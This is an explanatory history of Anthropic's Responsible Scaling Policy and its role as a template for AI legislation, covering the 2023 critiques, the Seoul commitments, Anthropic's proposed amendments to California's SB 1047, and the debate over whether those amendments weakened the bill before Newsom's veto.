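# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a Model for AI Law, 2023 to 2026

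## Company safety frameworks and the plan to turn them into law, 2023 to mid-2024

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy contains the company's own rules for managing the risk that one of its models might cause a catastrophe. No law required Anthropic to write it. Anthropic has since argued that laws should build on such documents, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to write and publish them. The European Union also drew on this approach for its code of practice for AI companies. Some critics say such laws favour large developers over small ones, and others say they crowd out stronger rules.

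A safety framework is a developer's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models. The RSP was the first, and most later frameworks share its basic design.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to disasters that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

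The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reaches level 3 if, for instance, access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security strong enough that hackers and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each danger and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2.

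To catch models crossing a threshold, Anthropic promised to test them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It also aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering one round of tests should then still be below the dangerous level at the next.

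The policy left level 4 undefined, and Anthropic promised only to define it before training a level 3 model. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, including its promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in its 2026 rewrite.

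### Why the designers wanted law to follow

The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group asked developers to state which abilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point they would have to stop. It wanted governments eventually to require tests for dangerous abilities, and to restrict models where nothing else would contain the risk. Nobody yet knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or which safeguards each result should require, and companies could find this out faster than legislators could.

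METR expected this to happen in stages. More than one developer would adopt a policy within months. Outsiders would compare the policies and criticize their weak points, while the developers learned from running the tests. Regulators could then adopt practices that had already worked somewhere and hire the people who had run them. Outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, so METR did not expect the law simply to copy the companies' policies.

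Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, has named three original goals. The first was pressure inside the company. Once a developer had said publicly that a certain kind of model was unsafe without a certain safeguard, its staff would work hard to have the safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was broader agreement about the risks and what might reduce them. The third, which matters most for this history, was a testbed for regulation. Legislators would find it easier to require a safeguard that several large developers already used or had at least endorsed. Karnofsky hoped company practice would serve as a "floor" for the law if political will was strong, though it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

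Karnofsky gave this account in 2026, while defending a looser version of the policy, so hindsight may have made it neater. The part about law matches what he wrote at the time. His *We're not ready* (2023) contains the same two-way prediction, along with his view that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies impose on themselves. He also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal, which is harder to reconcile with the early documents. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

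In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that RSPs are "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for ...". Such a prototype can become law in quite different ways.

### Five ways to write a framework into law

A legislature can require a developer to have a framework, publish it, follow it, make it meet a standard, or get an authority's approval for it before selling a model. A hypothetical developer, Halvorsen AI, might have a two-page framework saying that the company takes biological risk seriously, will run whatever tests it thinks appropriate before each release, and will respond suitably to the results. The framework names no threshold and doesn't promise to hold a model back.

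| Legal duty | What Halvorsen has to do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Have a framework | Keep the two pages on file | Very little, since outsiders cannot see how thin they are |
| Publish it | Put the two pages on its website | Researchers, customers and reporters can compare them with rivals' frameworks, but the text can stay as it is |
| Follow it | Run some test before each release | The state can punish a broken promise, but Halvorsen has promised almost nothing |
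| Meet a standard | Rewrite the framework, with thresholds and safeguards that satisfy the standard | The weak framework is itself a violation |
| Obtain approval | Submit the framework to an authority and wait | The model stays off the market until the authority agrees |

A law that requires developers only to have, publish and follow a framework is a transparency mandate. It makes them disclose their safety practices truthfully but doesn't specify what those practices must be. A prescriptive rule sets the safety standard itself or lets a regulator set it. Requiring approval before release is the strictest version, because the authority acts before the public can use the model and the developer bears any losses from delay.

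If the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a careful lawyer would advise them to promise less, because a developer with forty pages of precise commitments has many more ways to break the law than Halvorsen does. Publishing the frameworks encourages developers to promise more, provided that somebody reads them and the developers mind looking bad.

Anthropic conceded in 2024 that under transparency alone, companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It suggested that regulators could name the dangers every framework must address and judge whether each company's response was reasonable, leaving the details to companies. Regulators could also specify the standard in full, or compare frameworks and act against developers that fell clearly below current best practice. Anthropic did not list approval before release among the options. It said it was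 unsure which mechanism was best and insisted only that it be flexible.

In the United States, it also matters whether Congress or a state writes the law, because federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Anthropic preferred a federal statute, with state laws as a backstop in case Congress moved too slowly, and it noted that a federal law could preempt state laws. A federal transparency mandate could therefore strengthen requirements, or weaken them if it displaced a stricter state law.

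### The objections of 2023

Critics immediately saw that company policies could become law, and several objected. The most detailed attack came from Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international standards bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared the new policies with how other dangerous industries manage risk. A nuclear operator first sets a tolerable level of risk, defined by probability and severity. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until the total falls below that level. US regulators, for example, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years.

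Campos argued that RSPs skip the first step because they name an ability that would be worrying without stating how likely a catastrophe is at that level. Anthropic had written that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell afterwards whether a company had managed its risks badly or been unlucky.

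*Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assessed Anthropic's policy against British government guidance and reached a similar conclusion. In the literature it surveyed, the maximum tolerable rate for accidents that kill a thousand people or more ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in ten billion years. The institute thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that, and it wanted a government or industry body to set common thresholds. Neither critique shows that anyone could have calculated such odds for an AI model in 2023. Campos answered that a company that cannot estimate the risk has not shown that going ahead is safe.

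Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a cautious developer might continue past its own limits if reckless rivals were doing so, as long as it openly admitted that this was no longer safe. Campos replied that every company thinks of itself as the responsible one, so the exception cancels the commitment. He granted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause.

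Campos expected companies to argue that pausing was unrealistic and to lobby for a weak version of the framework as law. He thought legislators would accept it because the difference between a weak framework and a strong one lay in details that nobody had quantified. He wanted a plainer name, "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and a notice on each document that it was not a policy recommendation. The day after his post, METR revised its page to state that RSPs were a first step for companies, not designed for policymakers and no substitute for regulation. METR credited reader feedback for the change but named no readers.

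Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the RSP, defended starting with company policy in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Under his plan, companies would first commit to stop at certain levels of model ability until they met certain safety targets. Governments would then make those commitments compulsory for everyone, and preferably stricter. Later, a developer would have to show that it understood the inner workings of a powerful model before building a bigger one. Hubinger accepted that nobody yet knew how to test for such understanding. He wanted to start with companies because, he argued, governments are good at dealing with the last fifth of an industry once the rest has signed up, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than current ones.

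In his reply to Campos, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but he cared more about whether writing RSPs into law now would make better law easier or harder to pass later. He expected it to be easier, because new openings for legislation would keep coming as AI grew in economic importance. Campos thought there was too little time for a second round of legislation. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of METR's design, sided with Hubinger, but wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he believed they made regulation harder.

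The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Karnofsky's fallback, in which political will is weak and company practice becomes most of the law, was the outcome Campos feared. Karnofsky thought it would be better than having no law, while Campos thought it would be hard to undo. Neither side had much evidence in 2023, and the defenders had ties to Anthropic. Hubinger worked there, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president.

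Other critics thought RSPs were already doing harm. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who wanted an immediate halt to work on human-level AI, complained that companies were using RSPs to "safety-wash" continued growth and to make a moratorium look extreme. The complaint about a moratorium had some basis. On a podcast in October 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the policy and called an outright pause an "extreme position" that made little sense to him, according to a participant who quoted him in the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*. Leahy and Gabe also accused RSP supporters of lying if they privately favoured a halt. One reader replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15.

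A commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that RSPs "support regulatory capture", introducing a term that would be applied to Anthropic for years. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it regulates. He objected that a company would write its own risk rules, persuade governments to adopt them, and so escape stricter ones, not that the rules would burden smaller rivals, which is another form of regulatory capture.

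### Other companies follow, and the Seoul commitments

When Hubinger wrote in October 2023, only Anthropic had an RSP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks under other names. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

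The signers adopted the RSP's basic structure. According to the UK Government, each company would publish a framework stating at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how it would keep the risk below that point. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signers without a framework had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to produce one. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If they had settled on any, they would have had the beginnings of a common standard for judging the frameworks.

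The Seoul text was not legally binding, and the companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Some companies did not keep even the commitment to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies among AI developers. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, all original signers, among those that had still published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not issued a framework for severe risks. Most of the best-known American developers had adopted policies voluntarily, and Hubinger expected governments to use law to deal with the kind of companies that had not.

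## What Anthropic asked California to change in SB 1047, July to September 2024

In 2024, California came close to requiring every developer of very large AI models to write a safety framework similar to Anthropic's RSP. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the requirement in February as Senate Bill 1047, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1. The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, was still amending the bill in July, when Anthropic sent the Assembly a long list of proposed changes.

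### The bill in July 2024

The July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Legislators use this number of operations, known as training compute, as a rough measure of a model's capability. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

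Before training such a model, a developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The bill's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to specify the developer's tests and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to state when the developer would shut the model down. If the finished model posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not release it.

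A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols and issue guidance that developers had to consider. Each year a senior executive would certify to the Division, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and, from 2028, would need a yearly outside audit.

The attorney general could sue over any violation. From 2026, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a $100 million model, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million. The state could seek a fine without showing that anyone had suffered harm, but a court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the state showed harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

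The bill would not have required developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. In its June analysis of a slightly earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. The committee also thought the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers "already claim to implement".

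### The "safety core"

On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised its support if the legislature made every change it requested. If the committee accepted only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the result.

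Anthropic liked the bill's basic idea. It described the bill's protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its RSP and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer called Magic. It had by then applied the RSP to two major product launches, and considered the policy effective and a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a $100 million model. It wanted to reduce the bill to a "safety core" that would require developers to have such a plan, require them to be open and honest about how it works, and give them an incentive to make it effective.

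But Anthropic also cited its experience with the RSP to argue against enforcing the details. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and the first launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that the field was too young for the state to set standards and punish developers for missing them. It also doubted that a new agency with no experience building such models would choose the right standards, and warned that the Division's wide powers could harm start-ups and independent developers.

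The RSP and the bill's protocols differed most in who would judge them. Only Anthropic could enforce the RSP, but the July bill would have let the state challenge the content of a developer's protocol in court. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for deciding whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of similar developers.

### Liability instead of fines

Anthropic proposed that any developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train should have to write and publish a protocol. The state would have no say in the protocol's contents, and before any harm occurred it would enforce only honesty and transparency. If a deficient protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause the damage.

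Under the detailed list of amendments, the state could also act against a developer that failed to carry out its own protocol, or against an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic called shared liability the core of its proposal, and explained it by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, and therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. After a catastrophe, a court would ask whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", and the quality of its protocol would count as evidence.

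Anthropic called this approach deterrence and contrasted it with pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred. It argued that developers know their own models better than an agency does and that fear of liability would push them to use that knowledge. Anthropic also hoped to win over people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". But a developer that considers a catastrophe impossible has little reason to fear a lawsuit over one, and a catastrophe would harm the public as well as the developer.

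### What Anthropic got

The Appropriations Committee approved an amended bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy's legislative log. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), though some people thought they weakened the bill. The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August. The table compares the July text and Anthropic's main requests with the version the Legislature passed at the end of the month.

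| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | New body to issue guidance, review certifications and update the compute threshold | Abolish it, and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Partly granted: no Division, but the agency updates the threshold, issues guidance and writes binding rules for auditors, under a nine-member board |
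| Fines before harm | Available for any violation | Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, unpublished or ignored protocols, false statements, and imminent catastrophic risk | Granted, and more: developers face fines over their safety duties only after harm or when there is an imminent risk |
| Court orders before harm | Only when there is an imminent risk | Same limits as for fines | Refused: the attorney general can seek an order over any violation |
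| Content of the protocol | Must provide "reasonable assurance" | Leave it to the company, and consider its quality after a catastrophe | Partly granted: "reasonable care" is the standard, but the list of required contents remains |
| Perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Remove | Granted: a signed statement instead |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Remove | Refused |
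| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Refused |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, including some contractors, who report violations or any dangerous model | Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Mostly refused: contractors can share the developer's internal reporting process, but the protection stays broad |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and computing power | Remove | Granted |
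| Adapting another developer's model | Full duties above a compute threshold | Full duties only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Mostly granted: a $10 million minimum |

The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the final bill, those violations carried a fine only if they caused harm or created an imminent risk. The harm could be less than a catastrophe, such as a single death or damage to property.

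The amendments went the other way on court orders. The July text had allowed them only after harm had occurred or when a risk was imminent. The final text dropped that condition, along with the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. He wrote that the state's courts grant an injunction only against a threat of irreparable injury, so the attorney general would still have had to meet a high standard.

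The legislature also brought the first yearly audits forward from 2028 to 2026, although the Government Operations Agency had until 2027 to write the rules for them. Developers would have to publish the audit reports, with redactions. Anthropic had not asked for any change to the audits.

The new standard, "reasonable care", is the most common one in American injury law, according to Calvin, and means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. Anthropic had requested a similar clause, but it wanted the quality of a protocol to matter only once a catastrophe had happened, whereas the new standard required developers to take reasonable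 care from the start.

Anthropic also got part of a smaller change it wanted to the testing rules. It had complained that a developer cannot describe every test in advance when training takes several months. The final bill let developers record the specific tests before release instead of before training, but the records still had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

### A weak protocol and no accident

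The three versions would have treated Halvorsen AI, the hypothetical developer with the two-page framework, quite differently. Suppose the bill is in force and Halvorsen spends $200 million on computing power in 2026 to train a model. In its framework, Halvorsen still promises only some tests and a suitable response. It publishes the framework, follows it and describes it honestly, and nothing has gone wrong.

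Under the July bill, Halvorsen has broken the law, because its protocol names no specific tests and doesn't state when it would shut the model down. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $20 million, and up to $60 million for a later violation. Halvorsen's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and could not honestly do so. But no court could order Halvorsen to shut down or delete the model unless there was harm or an imminent risk.

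Under Anthropic's version, Halvorsen has complied fully, and the state could step in only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The two-page protocol would start to matter if, for instance, a terrorist used the model to build a weapon that killed thousands of people. The victims could then cite the protocol as evidence that Halvorsen had not taken reasonable care. If the thin protocol had materially contributed to the attack, Halvorsen might have to pay part of the damages.

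Under the bill as passed, Halvorsen has broken the law but faces no fine yet. The attorney general could ask for an injunction ordering Halvorsen to write a proper protocol, and a court could grant it if it agreed that the danger justified one. An outside auditor would have to report the violation, and Halvorsen would have to publish the report. If the violation then caused even one death, the attorney general could seek the $20 million.

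### The letter to the governor

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent the company's second letter on the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. He judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this". He gave arguments for and against the bill but did not ask Newsom to sign it.

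Amodei thought that requiring companies to have a protocol and be honest about it would be a major improvement with very little downside. Some companies still had none, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He also welcomed the link between liability and the quality of a protocol. He expected the bill to encourage companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, and thought companies like Anthropic could manage the work of complying.

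He said the details of each protocol were "up to" the companies, which was only partly true. A protocol still had to state objective requirements that an outsider could check, describe a testing procedure and explain when the developer would shut a model down.

Amodei's first concern was that audits might bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Government Operations Agency's guidance to developers would not be binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and auditors would check whether developers had taken reasonable care. He found the wording ambiguous, though he did not expect it to lead to unnecessary enforcement. He also worried that the attorney general "retains broad authority" to seek court orders before any harm. The word "retains" described the change poorly, because the July text had required harm or an imminent risk for such orders. His remaining complaints were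 about requests the legislature had refused, on customer checks, incident reports and whistleblowers. Amodei thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

He then named three elements that he considered essential in any law on the most advanced models, whether or not Newsom signed this one:

- **Transparency about safety practices.** The public and legislators should be able to find out whether companies follow their plans and what their tests show.
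- **Incentives to make the plans work.** Amodei wanted companies to face something stronger than public disapproval, such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.
- **As little collateral damage as possible.** The law should impose only the burdens needed to prevent catastrophic risk. Amodei blamed part of the opposition to SB 1047 on supporters who had underrated this until late in the process.

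Amodei thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. In the same letter, he warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, so by his own estimates the danger could arrive before the rules. He also doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Meta had argued that the bill would hurt innovation, especially in models that anyone can download and modify. The Los Angeles Times reported that eight of California's members of the US House of Representatives had urged Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

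In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

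None of these objections came from Anthropic's letters. Anthropic had accepted the $100 million threshold, and in August Amodei had noted without complaint that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. Newsom did not mention pre-harm enforcement, the deadline for incident reports or the whistleblower rules. If his message gave his real reasons, granting the rest of Anthropic's requests would not have saved the bill.

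Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on a different approach. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called AI companies' voluntary commitments admirable but unenforceable, and said the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

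## The dispute over whether Anthropic weakened SB 1047

Some of SB 1047's supporters blamed Anthropic for weakening it. They complained that the company had used its reputation as the careful AI developer to take away the state's power to act before harm occurred, and had then withheld clear support while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Critics made a similar charge in 2026 over a leaked draft of a federal bill.

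### The charge and who made it

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that Anthropic's July proposal was like banning the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Garrison Lovely (2024) quoted a researcher at a leading AI company who said their safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

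A writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, went through the letter clause by clause in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. They concluded that Anthropic wanted to remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes, and that a company mainly worried about an irreversible disaster would have asked for different changes. But the writer was unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm, and expected Anthropic's version to do less good and less harm.

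Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024) that he was "baffled" to see Anthropic "terrified of absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement". That overstated Anthropic's position, since its July letter kept some narrow grounds for enforcement before harm. He also thanked Amodei for the August letter and thought its details would have been consistent with a full endorsement.

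Amodei did not endorse SB 1047 in his August letter to California's governor. The subject line of such a letter normally includes a position. OpenAI (2024) wrote "OPPOSE" in its own letter about the bill, and Anthropic had written "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in July, but in August Anthropic gave only the bill's number and author. Mowshowitz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, introduced the August letter with the words "This isn't an endorsement". Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

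Wiener and the bill's sponsors did not publicly join the criticism. Wiener told Lovely that his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, though he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. After the amendments, he said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that he "would not agree to amendments that would make it weak". When Newsom vetoed the bill, one of the sponsors blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in a press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which did not mention Anthropic. Their silence is weak evidence in the company's favour, because Wiener had accepted the amendments himself and had little reason to attack the large developer closest to his side.

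### The powers that the amendments removed

The most important loss was the state's power to fine a developer for a poor protocol before anything had gone wrong. But a large developer could have treated a first fine, at most $10 million for a $100 million model, as a business expense. A court order could have disrupted its plans far more, and the amendments had made orders easier to seek. KQED left out this change when it reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

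Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, also thought the change mattered less than it seemed, because "fancy lawyers will scare most companies into complying". Lovely agreed with him in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. But an injunction requires a threat of irreparable injury. Fines would have been useful against a developer like the hypothetical Halvorsen AI if its model did not yet pose that threat, and the amended bill would have given the attorney general no penalty to use against it.

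The amended bill also dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave no other state body the job of reviewing each developer's compliance. The LessWrong writer thought the chance of the state challenging a grossly inadequate testing plan might depend heavily on who worked in the division, and noted that courts have no AI experts. One reader added that if human-level AI was two or three years away, California could not wait until then to start building an agency, because building one would take another two or three years.

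Amodei thought the amended bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's requests and estimated that it got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighted by importance. He thought it had won three of the six major changes outright and most of two others.

Several safeguards, including the broad protection for whistleblowers, stayed in the bill only because the legislature rejected changes Anthropic wanted. The evidence that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final bill was weak.

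### Deterring a company that cannot pay

Anthropic proposed replacing fines with liability after a catastrophe, but much of that liability already existed. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would probably lose in court under current law and might also owe punitive damages. Anthropic had described its version of the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", the law on compensation for injuries.

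A reader of the LessWrong post raised a more basic problem with relying on lawsuits to make developers careful. The threat of a lawsuit works on a developer worth $5 billion when the possible damage is $1 billion, because the developer can pay that amount, but it can't pay for a $400 billion catastrophe. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't take more than it has.

Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could take a precaution that would lower the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the precaution saves $1 million on average, and a developer liable for the damage has reason to spend up to that amount. If the disaster would cost $400 billion, the precaution saves the public $400 million on average. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so the precaution is worth just $5 million to its owners. Owners who cared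 only about liability would refuse to spend $6 million on it.

The reader concluded that the law had to penalize the risk itself, as it does for nuclear plants, whose operators are fined for unsafe practices even if no accident follows. The fines in the July bill, though modest, could have done this. If the bill required the precaution and the developer expected to be caught, a $10 million fine would have outweighed the precaution's $5 million cost.

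The reader allowed that several billion-dollar disasters, months or years before the huge one, might teach developers to be careful while they could still pay. Another reader suggested requiring developers to buy very large insurance policies. That would work only if insurers could tell safe practices from unsafe ones and charge accordingly, and if some catastrophes were small enough for the insurer to survive. Amodei mentioned insurance rules in August, but Anthropic had not asked for any in July, so its proposal did not address the problem of a company that cannot pay.

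### Whether the bill needed the amendments

Anthropic's defenders argue that the company was trying to weaken the bill enough for it to become law. Wiener's explanation partly supports them. He told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, at a time when California had a huge budget deficit.

The votes suggest that the legislature was the smaller obstacle. The Senate passed an earlier, stronger version almost unanimously and approved the final one by 29 to 9, so the bill lost support there as it became milder. The Assembly never voted on the July text. The amended bill needed 41 votes there and got 48 (the Office of Senator Scott Wiener reports 49 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The July version would probably have passed too, though a determined campaign against it might have changed enough votes to defeat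 it.

Newsom was the greater threat to the bill. The legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, and Lovely reported that the bill's supporters had weakened it because they feared he would veto it. They had to guess what would satisfy him. Wiener said after the veto that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

The concessions won over a few people. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the result "very reasonable", and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, praised the changes. The organized opposition hardly changed its position. The eight members of Congress who urged a veto did so on the day the committee adopted the amendments, and OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote against the bill a week later.

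Industry pressure had also weakened the bill before Anthropic's July letter. In June, Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that lobbyists had pushed Wiener into narrowing the definition of the models the bill covered.

### What other companies did

OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, the same day as Amodei's. It supported the intent of some provisions but argued that national security risks, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were for the federal government to handle. It warned of a patchwork of state laws and of engineers leaving California, and it asked for no amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Amodei agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI pointed to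 three bills in Congress that it supported, on the federal AI Safety Institute, research resources and education, but Mowshowitz thought none of them could replace SB 1047.

The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill. It called the bill premature and said developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, might find it impossible to comply. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Google and Meta opposed it publicly. Microsoft took no official position but preferred a federal law. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, wrote on 26 August that California should "probably" pass the bill.

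Anthropic was therefore much friendlier to the bill than most of its rivals, though less direct than Musk. Its August letter also helped supporters answer predictions of disaster, since a leading developer had said it could accept the bill. Despite Clark's disclaimer, ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic sounded more critical of SB 1047 in September 2025, when it endorsed Wiener's next bill and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

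### Critics who thought the amended bill too harsh

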